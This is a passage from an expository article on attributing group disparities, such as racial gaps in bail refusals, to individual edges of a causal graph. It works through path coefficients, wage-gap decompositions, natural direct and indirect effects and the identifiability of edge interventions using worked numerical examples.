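# Attributing group disparities to individual edges of a causal graph

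## Causal graphs, total effects and the question of which edge carries a gap

Edge attribution is the attempt to determine how much of a difference in outcomes between two groups passes through each of the direct influences that connect group membership to the outcome. The outcome may be a job offer, a mortgage, a university place or a decision on whether to release a defendant on bail. The methods come mostly from statistics and computer science, and all start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows, or edges, represent direct influences.

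Bail decisions show why it is useful to attribute a disparity to individual edges. Suppose an agency finds that judges refuse bail more often to one racial group than to another, and has money for one remedy. It could try to change how judges decide, through training, guidelines or removing race from the case file. It could also try to raise employment in the group, because its members are less likely to have jobs and judges favor defendants who do. (Federal judges in the United States must take employment into account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Release And Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings (18 U.S.C. 3141 Et Seq.)*.) Both causes may contribute, and the agency wants to know how much of the gap each one explains. Ravishankar, Malviya and Ravindran (2021), in *A Causal Approach for Unfair Edge Prioritization and Discrimination Removal*, start from this situation, in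 which an agency on a limited budget must decide which source of unfairness to tackle first.

In violent felony cases in New York City in 2024, 49% of Black and Hispanic people faced bail or remand (detention without bail), compared with 38% of white people, according to figures from John Jay College's Data Collaborative for Justice cited in Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York’s Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026). Judges' decisions may contribute to this gap. Between 2021 and 2023, the city's own assessment tool recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people facing felony charges, but judges followed that advice only about half the time in nonviolent cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones, as Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports. A judge who overrides the tool may be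 reacting to the defendant's race, lack of a job, or something else, and a count of overrides can't distinguish between these reasons.

### The graph and its tables

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, called edges, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. A path is a chain of edges that follows the direction of the arrows, and a variable that lies on a path between two others is a mediator. The smallest graph that captures the agency's problem has three variables: R, the defendant's group (0 or 1); E, employment (1 for a defendant with a job); and J, the judge's decision (1 for a refusal of bail). Its edges are R→E, R→J and E→J. Group membership can affect the decision along two paths, R→J and R→E→J, and employment is the mediator on the second. The agency's choice between judges and jobs becomes a choice between acting on R→J and acting on R→E.

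Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that an arrow only allows for an influence, whose strength may be zero, whereas a missing arrow rules the influence out. Leaving out the arrow from J to E in the bail graph, for example, means assuming that the decision has no effect on whether the defendant had a job.

An edge is also direct only relative to the variables in the graph. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) studied 1,458,056 New York City arraignments (the hearings at which judges set bail) between 2008 and 2013. The pretrial release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for White defendants than for Black defendants. They used the near-random assignment of judges to cases to estimate how often each group would miss court or be arrested again if released, and so compare defendants of equal risk. On their most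 conservative estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points (62%) came from the release decisions themselves.

The 62% covers more than the share of the edge R→J, because it includes the effect of judges' use of race-neutral information, such as a criminal record, that differs between the groups. When the economists also held criminal history, type of crime and similar characteristics fixed, the 4.2-point estimate shrank by 0.7 points. Adding criminal record to the bail graph as a fourth variable would likewise move some of the influence from R→J to a new path. The study also does not quantify the other remedy, since it deliberately holds discrimination in policing, housing and the labour market fixed.

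A graph alone contains no quantities. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. R has no causes in the bail graph, so its table gives each group a probability of one half. The tables for E and J follow, with invented numbers. J has two alternative tables, one for each version of the example.

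| Group | Employment | Share of the group | Bail refused, additive version | Bail refused, interacting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R=0 | employed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R=0 | unemployed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| R=1 | employed | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| R=1 | unemployed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In the additive version, unemployment raises the probability of refusal by 0.3 in both groups, and belonging to group 1 raises it by 0.1 whether or not the defendant has a job. In the interacting version, the probability of refusal is 0.2 for employed defendants in both groups, but for unemployed defendants it is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in the other group. The two causes interact because the effect of each depends on the value of the other.

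One more assumption turns separate tables into a full description of the court. Every variable also has causes that nobody observed: a defendant's health, the judge's mood. If these unobserved causes are independent of one another, the model is Markovian. An illness that cost the defendant a job and also made the judge doubt that the defendant would turn up in court would break the assumption, because it would link E and J by a route the graph does not have. Researchers mark such hidden common causes with a dashed double-headed arrow and then speak of a semi-Markovian model, as in *PC-Fairness* (2019). In a Markovian model the probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table:

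P(r, e, j) = P(r) · P(e | r) · P(j | r, e)

In the additive version, the factorisation gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 that a defendant belongs to group 1, has no job and gets no bail.

### Setting a variable, and the total effect

The tables describe what happens when nobody interferes. To ask what a cause does, one imagines an intervention, which forces a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. The notation is do(R=1), as opposed to plain R=1 for merely observing the value. The calculation is simple: delete the forced variable's own table from the product, put the forced value wherever the variable appears in the remaining tables, and leave those tables alone. For the bail decision this gives

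P(J=1 | do(R=r)) = P(E=1 | r) · P(J=1 | r, E=1) + P(E=0 | r) · P(J=1 | r, E=0)

and the total effect of group membership is the difference between the two settings:

TE = P(J=1 | do(R=1)) − P(J=1 | do(R=0))

In the additive version, setting R to 0 gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26. Setting R to 1 gives 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48. The total effect is the difference, 0.22.

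In the interacting version, setting R to 0 gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22, and setting R to 1 gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50. The total effect is 0.28.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, describes the total effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first presented in 2001) as what a controlled experiment with random assignment would measure. No such experiment is possible here, because nobody can assign people to a race. Plečko and Bareinboim accept that no one means to set a protected attribute literally, but answer that the total effect still has an exact meaning once there is a model to compute it from. That seems right, but it makes the total effect only as trustworthy as the model, and for race there will never be a trial to check it against.

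In the bail example, though, the agency could have found 0.22 and 0.28 by comparing refusal rates in the court records. Suppose the additive version has 1,000 defendants, 500 from each group. Group 0 has 400 employed members, of whom the judges refuse 80, and 100 unemployed members, of whom they refuse 50, for a total of 130 refusals, or 26%. Group 1 has 200 employed and 300 unemployed members and 60 + 180 = 240 refusals, or 48%. The observed gap equals the total effect because R has no causes in the graph, so intervening on R removes no edges. *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023) states the general rule that setting a variable and observing it are equivalent when the variable has no ancestors. The rule also needs the Markovian assumption, since a hidden common cause of R and J would make the observed gap differ from the total effect even though no arrow in the graph pointed at R.

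Employment does have a cause in this example, and its observed refusal rate doesn't match the rate under an intervention. Of the 600 employed defendants, 400 come from group 0 and 200 from group 1, and the judges refuse 80 + 60 = 140 of them, or 23.3%. If an intervention gave all 1,000 defendants a job, the judges would refuse 100 from group 0 and 150 from group 1, or 25%. The employed defendants in the records do better partly because a larger share of them belong to group 0, which the judges favour, so reading the effect of a job directly from the records would overestimate it.

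The same can happen to a sensitive attribute. Ravishankar and colleagues give the example of religious belief, which literacy may influence. If literacy also influences the decision, a gap between believers and non-believers mixes the effect of belief with that of literacy. In Broward County, Florida, software that predicted reoffending classified non-white defendants as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white ones. Plečko and Bareinboim note that race was associated there with age and sex, which may themselves influence the prediction, so part of the gap may come from differences in age and sex that race did not cause. They call this part spurious and show that an observed gap always equals the total effect plus a spurious part. In the bail example the spurious part is zero by construction, so the whole gap can be attributed to the edges.

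### What a number on an edge would have to deliver

Suppose someone now tells the agency how much of the 0.22 or the 0.28 each edge carries. A statement such as "employment accounts for a third of the gap" seems to imply that each edge has a number, that the numbers sum to the total effect, and that the number for an edge predicts how the gap would change if somebody changed that edge. A method can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

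The bail graph has three edges, but R→E and E→J lie on the same path, so a sum over all three would double-count the influence that reaches the decision through employment. A sum makes sense only if every path from R to J contains exactly one of the edges in the sum. The two edges that leave R, which are also the agency's two options, meet this condition.

The average effects along single edges need not add up to the joint influence of the causes. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) discusses a variable Y with two causes, X and Z, which behave like independent fair coins. Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Setting X to either value leaves the probability that Y is 1 at one half, so the average effect of X on Y is zero, and the same holds for Z. Both edges therefore have an average effect of zero, even though X and Z together determine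 Y completely.

Numbers that do add up can still be useless as forecasts. Take the rule "divide the gap equally between the edges that leave the sensitive attribute". It always gives the right sum. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two imaginary universities, loosely modelled on a well-known dispute over admissions at Berkeley, on which one can try it. At both, half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments. The first university ignores the applicant's sex and admits 10% of arts applicants and 80% of science applicants, which comes to 45% of women and 59% of men. The second ignores the department and admits 10% of women and 24% of men. The gap is 14 points at both, and the rule credits 7 points to the direct edge from sex to admission and 7 to the edge from sex to department. If the universities removed sex from the application form, and nothing else on it gave the applicant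 away, the gap at the first would stay at 14 points and the gap at the second would vanish. The rule forecasts a fall of 7 in both cases and is wrong both times. (Admission rates by department would tell the two universities apart at once. The overall gap does not.)

A forecast also needs a precise account of the change. Pearl observes that many policies switch off one route of influence rather than fix a variable at a value. His example is a law that forbids employers to ask applicants about their sex. If nothing else reveals it, any remaining difference in hiring must come through qualifications, and a policymaker might want to predict its size from data that predate the law. In the bail court, a jobs programme that raises employment in group 1 from 0.4 to 0.8 changes the edge R→E, whereas do(E=1) gives everybody a job. "Removing the edge" R→J is ambiguous, because judges who no longer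 know a defendant's group might treat everyone as they used to treat group 0, as they used to treat group 1, or somewhere in between, and each of these changes has its own result.

Even when the change to each edge is fully specified and the forecasts are correct, the effects may not add up to the gap. In a harsher hypothetical court, everyone in group 0 has a job, no one in group 1 does, and the judges refuse bail only to unemployed members of group 1. The gap is 100 points. It would fall to zero if the judges treated everyone as they treat group 0, and also if everyone in group 1 had a job. Each edge alone therefore accounts for all 100 points, and the two effects sum to 200. Changing the edges one after the other brings the sum back to 100, but whichever edge changes first is then credited with the whole gap. The forecast for changing the judges' behavior also depends on how they would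 treat an unemployed defendant from group 0, and this court has none. Janzing and colleagues assume that such entries in the tables exist, and acknowledge that observational data cannot supply them. The interacting version of the bail example is a milder case of this overlap, since a defendant's group matters to the judges there only when the defendant is out of work.

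## 1921 to 2001: path coefficients, and why shares stop adding up when causes interact

Path analysis, the oldest method for putting numbers on the arrows of a causal graph, avoids this kind of overlap by assuming that causes never interact. The American geneticist Sewall Wright wanted to know how much heredity and environment each contributed to the coat patterns of guinea pigs. According to *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024), controlled experiments could not answer the question, and neither could a correlation, which combines all the routes that connect two variables. Wright invented path analysis in 1918 to separate those routes and developed it in papers of 1920 and 1921.

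Sewall Wright drew a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and gave each arrow a path coefficient. The coefficient is the standard deviation the effect would have if only that cause varied, divided by the standard deviation it actually has. The correlation between two variables is the sum, over all the paths that connect them, of the product of the coefficients along each path.

Two guinea pigs from one litter resemble each other because they have the same mother, the same father and the same surroundings before and after birth. Wright therefore wrote their correlation as a sum of three products, h²a²b² + h²a²b² + e². Here h is the coefficient on the arrow from an animal's genes to its coat, a and b are the coefficients on the arrows that carry genes from parent to offspring, and e is the coefficient on the arrow from the litter's environment to the coat. He took a and b from Mendel's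 laws of inheritance and the correlations from his animals, and solved for the rest. In a group that mated at random, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation in coat pattern, and irregularities of development accounted for 57.5%, which left very little for the environment.

The method needs strong assumptions, which Dong lists: every influence is linear, influences add up, nothing feeds back on itself, and the direct causes of a variable do not interact. The coefficients also depend on the diagram, so reversing an arrow may change them even when the data come from the same animals.

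The additive version of the bail example meets these assumptions. Let U be 1 for a defendant without a job and 0 otherwise. The probability of refusal is then 0.2 + 0.1 × R + 0.3 × U. The edge R→J contributes 0.10. Belonging to group 1 raises the probability of unemployment by 0.4, and unemployment raises the probability of refusal by 0.3, so the path R→E→J contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The two contributions add up to the total effect, 0.22. These coefficients are in plain probabilities, whereas Wright used standard deviations. In *Towards Conditional Path Analysis*, Peña explains that when variables are not standardised, each path's product must be multiplied by the variance of the variable where the path begins. In Wright's units, the correlation between group and refusal is 0.228, of which R→J contributes 0.104 and R→E→J contributes 0.124. The shares are about 45% and 55% in both units.

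The order in which the edges change doesn't matter either. Judges refuse 26% of defendants in group 0. If judges treated them as they treat group 1, the rate would rise to 36%, and if the group's employment then fell to group 1's level, the rate would rise to 48%. If employment changed first, the rate would go from 26% to 38% and then to 48%. R→J adds 10 points in both orders, and R→E adds 12.

Wright's guinea-pig percentages are shares of variance, which are the squares of path coefficients. They could sum to 100% because he assumed the causes were independent, but group and employment are not. In the additive version, the squared coefficients give group 1.1% of the variance in the judges' decisions and employment 9.3%, but the two together account for 12.9%. The extra 2.5 points or so arise because group 1 also has fewer jobs, and they can't be assigned to either cause alone. So even in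 a linear model, the variance can't be fully divided between the two causes, though the gap can.

### Edges in series

In the additive version, removing R→E would stop group from affecting employment and reduce the gap by 0.12. Separately removing E→J would also reduce it by 0.12, and removing R→J would reduce it by 0.10. These three reductions sum to 0.34, which is more than the total effect of 0.22.

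In a linear model, such a sum counts each path's effect once for every edge on the path, which gives 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.12 = 0.34 here. Adding intermediate variables to a path therefore increases the sum. If the agency added schooling between group and employment, and group affected employment only through schooling, the sum would be 1 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.12 = 0.46, although nothing in the court or the job market had changed.

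The 0.12 can't be split between R→E and E→J either. Their coefficients are 0.4 and 0.3, but the ratio between them depends on the units used for employment, so it doesn't justify giving R→E the larger share. If employment is measured in months worked per year instead of in years, the coefficient of R→E becomes twelve times larger and that of E→J twelve times smaller, while their product stays at 0.12. That leaves the two edges out of R as candidates for shares, and assigning shares to them becomes difficult when the causes interact.

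### Death rates and wage gaps

Statisticians faced that difficulty long before they used graphs to describe it. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for comparing the death rates of two populations. One population may have the higher rate because its members are older, because people of the same age die more often, or both. In 1973 two economists, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, separately published a similar method for wages, based on linear regression. It estimates how much of a pay gap comes from differences in characteristics such as education, and how much from differences in how much workers are paid for the same characteristics.

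Neither economist knew of Kitagawa's work, according to Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. They show that the two methods give the same result when the outcome has two values, the characteristics are categories, and the researcher fits ordinary linear regressions. The bail court meets these conditions, so one calculation covers both methods. Employment replaces age or education, and the judges' refusal rates for employed and unemployed defendants replace death rates or wages.

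Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, sets out the version with three components. Let X₁ and X₀ be the average characteristics of the two groups, and β₁ and β₀ the regression coefficients, which measure how much each characteristic counts in each group. Then

gap = (X₁ − X₀) · β₀ + X₀ · (β₁ − β₀) + (X₁ − X₀) · (β₁ − β₀)

In the interacting version the unemployment rates are 0.6 and 0.2, so X₁ − X₀ is 0.4. Unemployment raises the probability of refusal by 0.1 in group 0 and by 0.5 in group 1, so β₁ − β₀ is also 0.4. Employed defendants face the same rate in both groups, so nothing else differs. The components are

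- 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the difference in employment,
- 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the difference in treatment,
- 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the interaction.

The last number is easier to understand as a count of people. With 500 defendants in each group, the judges refuse bail to 250 in group 1 and 110 in group 0, a difference of 140. Group 1 has 200 more unemployed members, and at group 0's refusal rates, 20 of those 200 would be refused bail because they are unemployed. At group 0's employment rate, group 1 would still have 100 unemployed members, and 40 of them would be refused bail because of the judges' harsher treatment. The remaining 80 refusals come from applying the harsher treatment to the 200 additional unemployed. These refusals require both causes, because with equal employment those 200 people would have had jobs, and with equal treatment unemployment would have led to refusals for only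 the 20 already counted.

The formula uses group 0 as the baseline. With group 1 as the baseline, the components are 0.20 for employment, 0.24 for treatment, and −0.16 for the interaction. The total is still 0.28, but both main components have changed.

Many studies avoid the third component by dividing the gap into an "explained" part, due to characteristics, and an "unexplained" part, which they often read as discrimination. To do this they need a benchmark: the coefficients that would apply if nobody discriminated. If discrimination harms group 1 and leaves group 0 as it should be, the benchmark is group 0's coefficients. If the court unduly favours group 0, it is group 1's. Jann notes that Oaxaca called this an "index number problem". Other economists proposed compromises, such as the average of the two sets of coefficients, or the coefficients from one regression on everybody's records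 together. Applied to the interacting version, the four benchmarks give:

| Benchmark | Explained by employment | Unexplained | Unexplained share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| group 0's coefficients | 0.04 | 0.24 | 86% |
| group 1's coefficients | 0.20 | 0.08 | 29% |
| average of the two | 0.12 | 0.16 | 57% |
| regression on all records together | 0.16 | 0.12 | 43% |

Choosing a benchmark means assuming how judges would decide in a court without discrimination, and we can't check that assumption against the court's records. Some benchmarks are still worse than others. Jann objects to the regression on all records together, because it can move part of the unexplained gap into the explained part. This happens in the additive version, where unemployment raises the probability of refusal by 0.3 in both groups. The explained part should be 0.12 on any benchmark, but the combined regression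 gives 0.137. Most of the unemployed are in group 1, so the regression attributes some of the effect of group membership to unemployment. Jann recommends always including group membership as a variable in that regression, which brings the explained part back to 0.12 here.

A finer division of the unexplained part can be even less stable. Researchers sometimes separate what they attribute to group membership as such (the difference between the regression intercepts) from what they attribute to the different weight of a characteristic. Jann shows that this division depends on which value of the characteristic is coded as zero. In the interacting version, with group 1's coefficients as the benchmark, the unexplained part is 0.08. If the researcher codes unemployment as 1, the intercepts are the refusal rates for employed defendants, 0.2 in both groups, and group membership as such accounts for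 nothing. If the researcher codes employment as 1 in the same data, the intercepts are the rates for unemployed defendants, 0.7 and 0.3. Group membership as such then accounts for 0.40, and the different weight of employment for −0.32.

Published shares of a pay gap depend on choices like these. Blinder compared white men with black men and with white women. His abstract, as reproduced by SciSpace, attributes 70% of the race gap and 100% of the sex gap to discrimination "of various sorts". He got these percentages by combining two kinds of wage equation that had very different implications for both gaps. Jann adds that the unexplained part includes the effects of any unobserved characteristics that differ between the groups. It would match the edge R→J only if the graph left out nothing relevant.

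### Natural direct and indirect effects

Pearl's 2001 paper defined direct and indirect effects for any causal model, linear or not. He started from a 1996 ruling in which a United States appeals court held that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. "Everything else" includes mediators such as qualifications, so Pearl had to decide what values to hold them at.

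One possibility is to fix the mediator at the same value for everybody, which gives the controlled direct effect. In the interacting version, this effect depends on the value chosen: it is 0 if everybody has a job and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if nobody does. In the additive version it is 0.1 either way, because the controlled direct effect in a linear model is the same at every value of the mediator.

The other possibility is to leave each person's mediator at the value it would naturally have under the starting condition. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. Fix the aspirin at some positive dose and the drug has a direct effect. Leave it at the level the untreated patient takes, which is none, and the effect is zero. He calls the effect computed in this second way the natural direct effect. For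 the move from R=0 to R=1 in a graph like the bail graph it is

NDE = Σₑ [P(J=1 | R=1, e) − P(J=1 | R=0, e)] · P(e | R=0)

where the sum runs over the two values of employment. The natural indirect effect keeps the treatment of group 0 and changes only the mediator:

NIE = Σₑ P(J=1 | R=0, e) · [P(e | R=1) − P(e | R=0)]

The indirect effect has no controlled counterpart, because the edge R→J contains no variable that one could hold fixed to block it. In Pearl's hiring example, the natural direct effect is the change in the number of men hired if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the change in that number if men had the same qualifications as women but employers still treated them as men.

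For the bail court, both formulas compare settings in which the judges treat defendants as members of one group while employment is distributed as in the other. The conditional probability tables are enough to calculate the outcomes in all of these settings, but in larger graphs the data may not determine them.

| Judges treat defendants as | Employment as in | Refused, additive version | Refused, interacting version |
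|---|---|---|---|
| group 0 | group 0 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| group 1 | group 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| group 0 | group 1 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| group 1 | group 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

In the interacting version, switching R→J alone gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, so the natural direct effect is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08. Switching R→E alone gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.26, so the natural indirect effect is 0.26 − 0.22 = 0.04. The two effects add up to 0.12, but the total effect is 0.28. The remaining 0.16 is the interaction that Kitagawa and the economists had found.

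Pearl proved that, with or without interaction, the total effect exactly equals the direct effect of moving from R=0 to R=1 minus the indirect effect of moving back. Moving back changes employment from group 1's level to group 0's while the judges keep treating defendants as group 1, which lowers refusals from 0.50 to 0.30. The total effect is therefore 0.08 − (−0.20) = 0.28. In a linear model, the indirect effects of moving forward and back differ only in sign, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects of moving forward. With interaction, the two indirect effects also differ in size, here 0.04 forward and 0.20 back.

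Some later work builds the reversal into the definition of the natural indirect effect. Díaz, Hejazi and colleagues (2020), in *Non-parametric efficient causal mediation with intermediate confounders*, define it with the exposure already at its new value, and find this appealing because the direct and indirect effects then sum to the total. The indirect effect in the bail court is 0.20, or 71% of the gap, under this definition and 0.04, or 14%, under Pearl's. Because both definitions use the same name, readers need to know which one produced a reported percentage.

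### One gap, several orders

A definition whose parts always sum to the total has fixed the order in which the edges are switched. If R→J switches first, it receives 0.08 and R→E receives the remaining 0.20. If R→J switches last, it receives 0.24 and R→E receives 0.04. The edge switched last receives the whole interaction of 0.16. R→J, the direct effect of group on the judges, therefore accounts for 29% or 86% of the gap, depending on the order. The economists made the same choice when they chose which group's coefficients to use, so the same percentages appear in the table of benchmarks.

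Both orders are valid, and both describe something the agency could do, but it can't read the shares as forecasts for separate remedies. The court now refuses 50% of group 1. Equal treatment by the judges would lower that rate to 26%, a reduction of 0.24, and equal employment would lower it to 30%, a reduction of 0.20. These reductions, each from removing one edge, sum to 0.44, more than one and a half times the gap, because each includes the full interaction of 0.16. Switching each edge on separately gives a sum of only 0.12, because neither effect includes the interaction.

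For an agency that can afford only one remedy, this matters less than it seems. Equal treatment is better than equal employment by 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, and comparing the two edges switched on alone gives the same difference, 0.08 − 0.04. With two edges, the interaction is common to both and cancels. It is a mistake to compare one edge's first-place number with the other's last-place number. Díaz and colleagues' definition makes that comparison, 0.20 against 0.08, and would rank employment far ahead of the judges.

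If k edges leave the sensitive attribute, they can switch in k! orders, which is 2 for two edges, 6 for three, 120 for five and more than three and a half million for ten. Many orders give an edge the same share, because its share depends only on which edges switched before it, not on their sequence. Even so, an edge among ten can have up to 512 different shares. With three or more edges, the ranking of edges by share can also depend on the order, since two edges may interact to different degrees with a third. Averaging over the orders gives each edge a single share, but anyone who uses the average has to justify it.

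### The scale on which one measures

The additive version avoids all this only because we have compared probabilities by taking their differences. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds, which here are the probability of refusal divided by the probability of release. For employed defendants in the additive version, the odds are 0.3/0.7 in group 1 and 0.2/0.8 in group 0, so belonging to group 1 multiplies the odds by 1.71. For unemployed defendants, the odds are 0.6/0.4 and 0.5/0.5, and the factor is 1.50. Belonging to group 1 raises the probability of refusal by 0.1 for both employed and unemployed defendants, but it multiplies the odds by more for the employed, so the two causes interact when effects are measured by odds.

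The shares then depend on the order again. If the additive version's refusal rates (0.26, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.48) are converted to log odds, R→J accounts for 49% of the gap when it switches first and 42% when it switches last. When the gap is measured as a difference in rates, R→J accounts for 45% in either order.

A change of scale can also remove an interaction. Oaxaca, in *The Persistence of Male-Female Earnings Differential*, writes the ratio of men's pay to women's as the product of a discrimination factor and a productivity factor. If the factors are 1.2 and 1.1, men earn 32% more, but the separate contributions of 20% and 10% add up to only 30%. Oaxaca takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so the two contributions add up to the whole gap: 0.182 + 0.095 = 0.278, up to rounding.

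No change of scale could do the same for the interacting version, where group membership affects only unemployed defendants, because on every scale the effect is zero for employed defendants and nonzero for unemployed ones. Differences between probabilities seem the right choice for an agency that wants to know how many more people would get bail, since multiplying them by the number of defendants gives a number of people. Odds do not convert to a number of people as directly.

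### Reporting the interaction openly

One can also report the interaction separately instead of dividing it up. In 2014, Tyler VanderWeele, a Harvard epidemiologist, proposed splitting an effect into four parts: one due to neither mediation nor interaction, one due only to interaction, one due to both, and one due only to mediation. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* restates this decomposition in general form.

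For the interacting version, take employment as the reference condition, as VanderWeele's method requires some fixed value of the mediator.

- The controlled direct effect is the effect of group on employed defendants, 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.
- The reference interaction is the additional effect of group on the unemployed, multiplied by the share of group 0 that is unemployed: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.
- The mediated interaction is the same additional effect, multiplied by the rise in unemployment that group membership causes: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
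- The pure indirect effect is the effect of unemployment in group 0, multiplied by the same rise: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

The parts sum to 0.28. The method divides the 0.08 of differential treatment further than the three components above do, and shows that all of it falls on the unemployed. An agency designing guidelines for judges could use this result, because guidelines about employed defendants would change nothing.

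The further division, however, depends on an arbitrary reference value. If we take unemployment as the reference instead, the controlled direct effect becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 and the reference interaction becomes −0.32. They still sum to 0.08, but as shares of the gap they are 143% and −114%, which are not useful. The mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect stay at 0.16 and 0.04.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that the mediated interaction, which statisticians often regard as a nuisance, can be informative in its own right. In the bail court it corresponds to 80 of the 140 additional refusals in group 1, and either remedy alone would prevent all 80. If the judges changed first, 120 fewer people would be refused bail, and a jobs programme that then closed the employment gap would prevent only 20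 more refusals. If the jobs programme came first, it would prevent 100 refusals, and the change in the judges would then prevent the other 40.

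## 2005 to 2016: which edge effects can be computed from data

Two of the four courts compared in the previous section are hypothetical. In one of them, judges treat everybody as a member of group 1 while people have the jobs of group 0. No court record describes such a defendant, so the refusal rate of 0.30 came from combining entries of two tables. Between 2005 and 2016, researchers worked out when such calculations are valid. They call an effect identified if the distribution of the observed data, given the assumed graph and model, determines its value. Identifying effects along the edges that leave the sensitive attribute requires a stronger assumption than identifying the total effect. The attribute's influence through an edge further down the graph may not be identified even if the records cover every variable.

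### Nested counterfactuals and edge interventions

E(0) is the employment a defendant would have as a member of group 0, and E(1) is the employment the same defendant would have as a member of group 1. Only one of the two ever happens. J(r, e) is the decision the judge would make if the defendant's group were r and their employment were e. J(1, E(0)) is then the decision on a defendant whom the judge treats as a member of group 1 but who has the employment they would have had in group 0. It is called a nested counterfactual because one hypothetical value is inside another. The natural direct effect compares J(1, E(0)) with J(0, E(0)).

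Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, treat nested counterfactuals as the results of interventions on edges. The ordinary do(R=1) is a node intervention, which sends the value 1 along every edge that leaves R. An edge intervention sets a value for each edge separately, so sending 1 along R→J and 0 along R→E produces J(1, E(0)). In their smoking example, if smoking harmed the heart only through nicotine, nicotine-free cigarettes would have the same effect on the heart as not smoking, but would leave smoking's other effects in place.

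Their edge g-formula computes the result. It keeps the product of conditional probability tables and, wherever R appears as a cause, inserts the value that travels along that particular edge:

P(J(1, E(0)) = 1) = Σₑ P(e | R=0) · P(J=1 | R=1, e)

In the interacting version this gives 0.30, as before. When all edges leaving R carry the same value, the formula reduces to the one for do(R=r).

### An assumption that spans two worlds

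The edge g-formula is valid only if J(1, e) is independent of E(0). That is, how judges would treat a person as a member of group 1 must be unrelated to whether that person would have had a job as a member of group 0.

Two causal models that share the bail graph differ on this point. The single-world model, which goes back to the epidemiologist James Robins, requires independence only among quantities that can occur together, such as E(1) and J(1, e). An idealised randomised trial could check this by assigning people to a group, recording their employment and then observing what the judges do. Pearl's multiple-worlds model, which corresponds to what we have called a Markovian model, requires the pair E(0) and E(1) to be independent of all versions of J at once. Checking that would require observing the same person look for work as a member of group 0 and stand before the judge as a member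 of group 1. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen allow for exceptions, such as special experimental designs or the logic gates of a digital circuit, but conclude that in general no experiment can test the multiple-worlds assumptions.

They also prove that the assumption is necessary. Under the single-world model, the data identify an edge intervention only if it is equivalent to a node intervention, meaning that it assigns the same value to all the relevant edges leaving a variable. Under the multiple-worlds model, the data identify every edge intervention.

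In the bail court example, the single-world model and the tables of the interacting version are compatible with any value of P(J(1, E(0)) = 1) from 0 to 0.40. The rate is 0.40 if everyone who would be out of work in group 0 would be refused as an unemployed member of group 1, and everyone who would be refused as an employed member of group 1 would have a job in group 0. It is 0 if there is no overlap in either case. Both arrangements give the same tables and the same results in any randomised trial of group and employment. If we add the plausible condition that judges never refuse someone with a job whom they would release without one, the range is still 0.20 to 0.40. The natural direct effect, which the previous section put at 0.08, could then be anything from −0.02 to 0.18.

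Such arrangements are contrived because they need a trait that ties a person's job prospects in one group to their treatment by judges in the other, yet produces no detectable association within either group. So the assumption may often be reasonable, but it rests on judgment rather than on the records.

The agency has another option if it can change what judges see. Suppose judges learn a defendant's group only from the case file, and the agency marks files at random as group 0 or group 1. A member of group 0 whose file reads "group 1" then has the employment of group 0 and the treatment of group 1, so the agency can count refusals among such defendants. Social scientists do something similar in audit studies, for example by sending employers the same résumé under names that suggest different races. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) uses this idea of separately adjustable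 components to build a theory of mediation that future randomised trials could test and that avoids counterfactuals spanning two worlds.

### What an experiment on an edge can reveal

If records and ordinary trials cannot determine the effect of an edge intervention, carrying one out must provide information that they do not. Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds in *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* that edge interventions are strictly more informative than node interventions.

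Their toy example has two machines that take three numbers. One computes x(y + z) with a single multiplication, and the other computes xy + xz with two. Nobody can see or change the inner steps. The outputs agree for any x, y and z. For x = 2 and y = z = 1, both are 4. But if x changes from 2 to 3 on the way into only one multiplication, the first machine returns 3 × 2 = 6 and the second returns 3 + 2 = 5.

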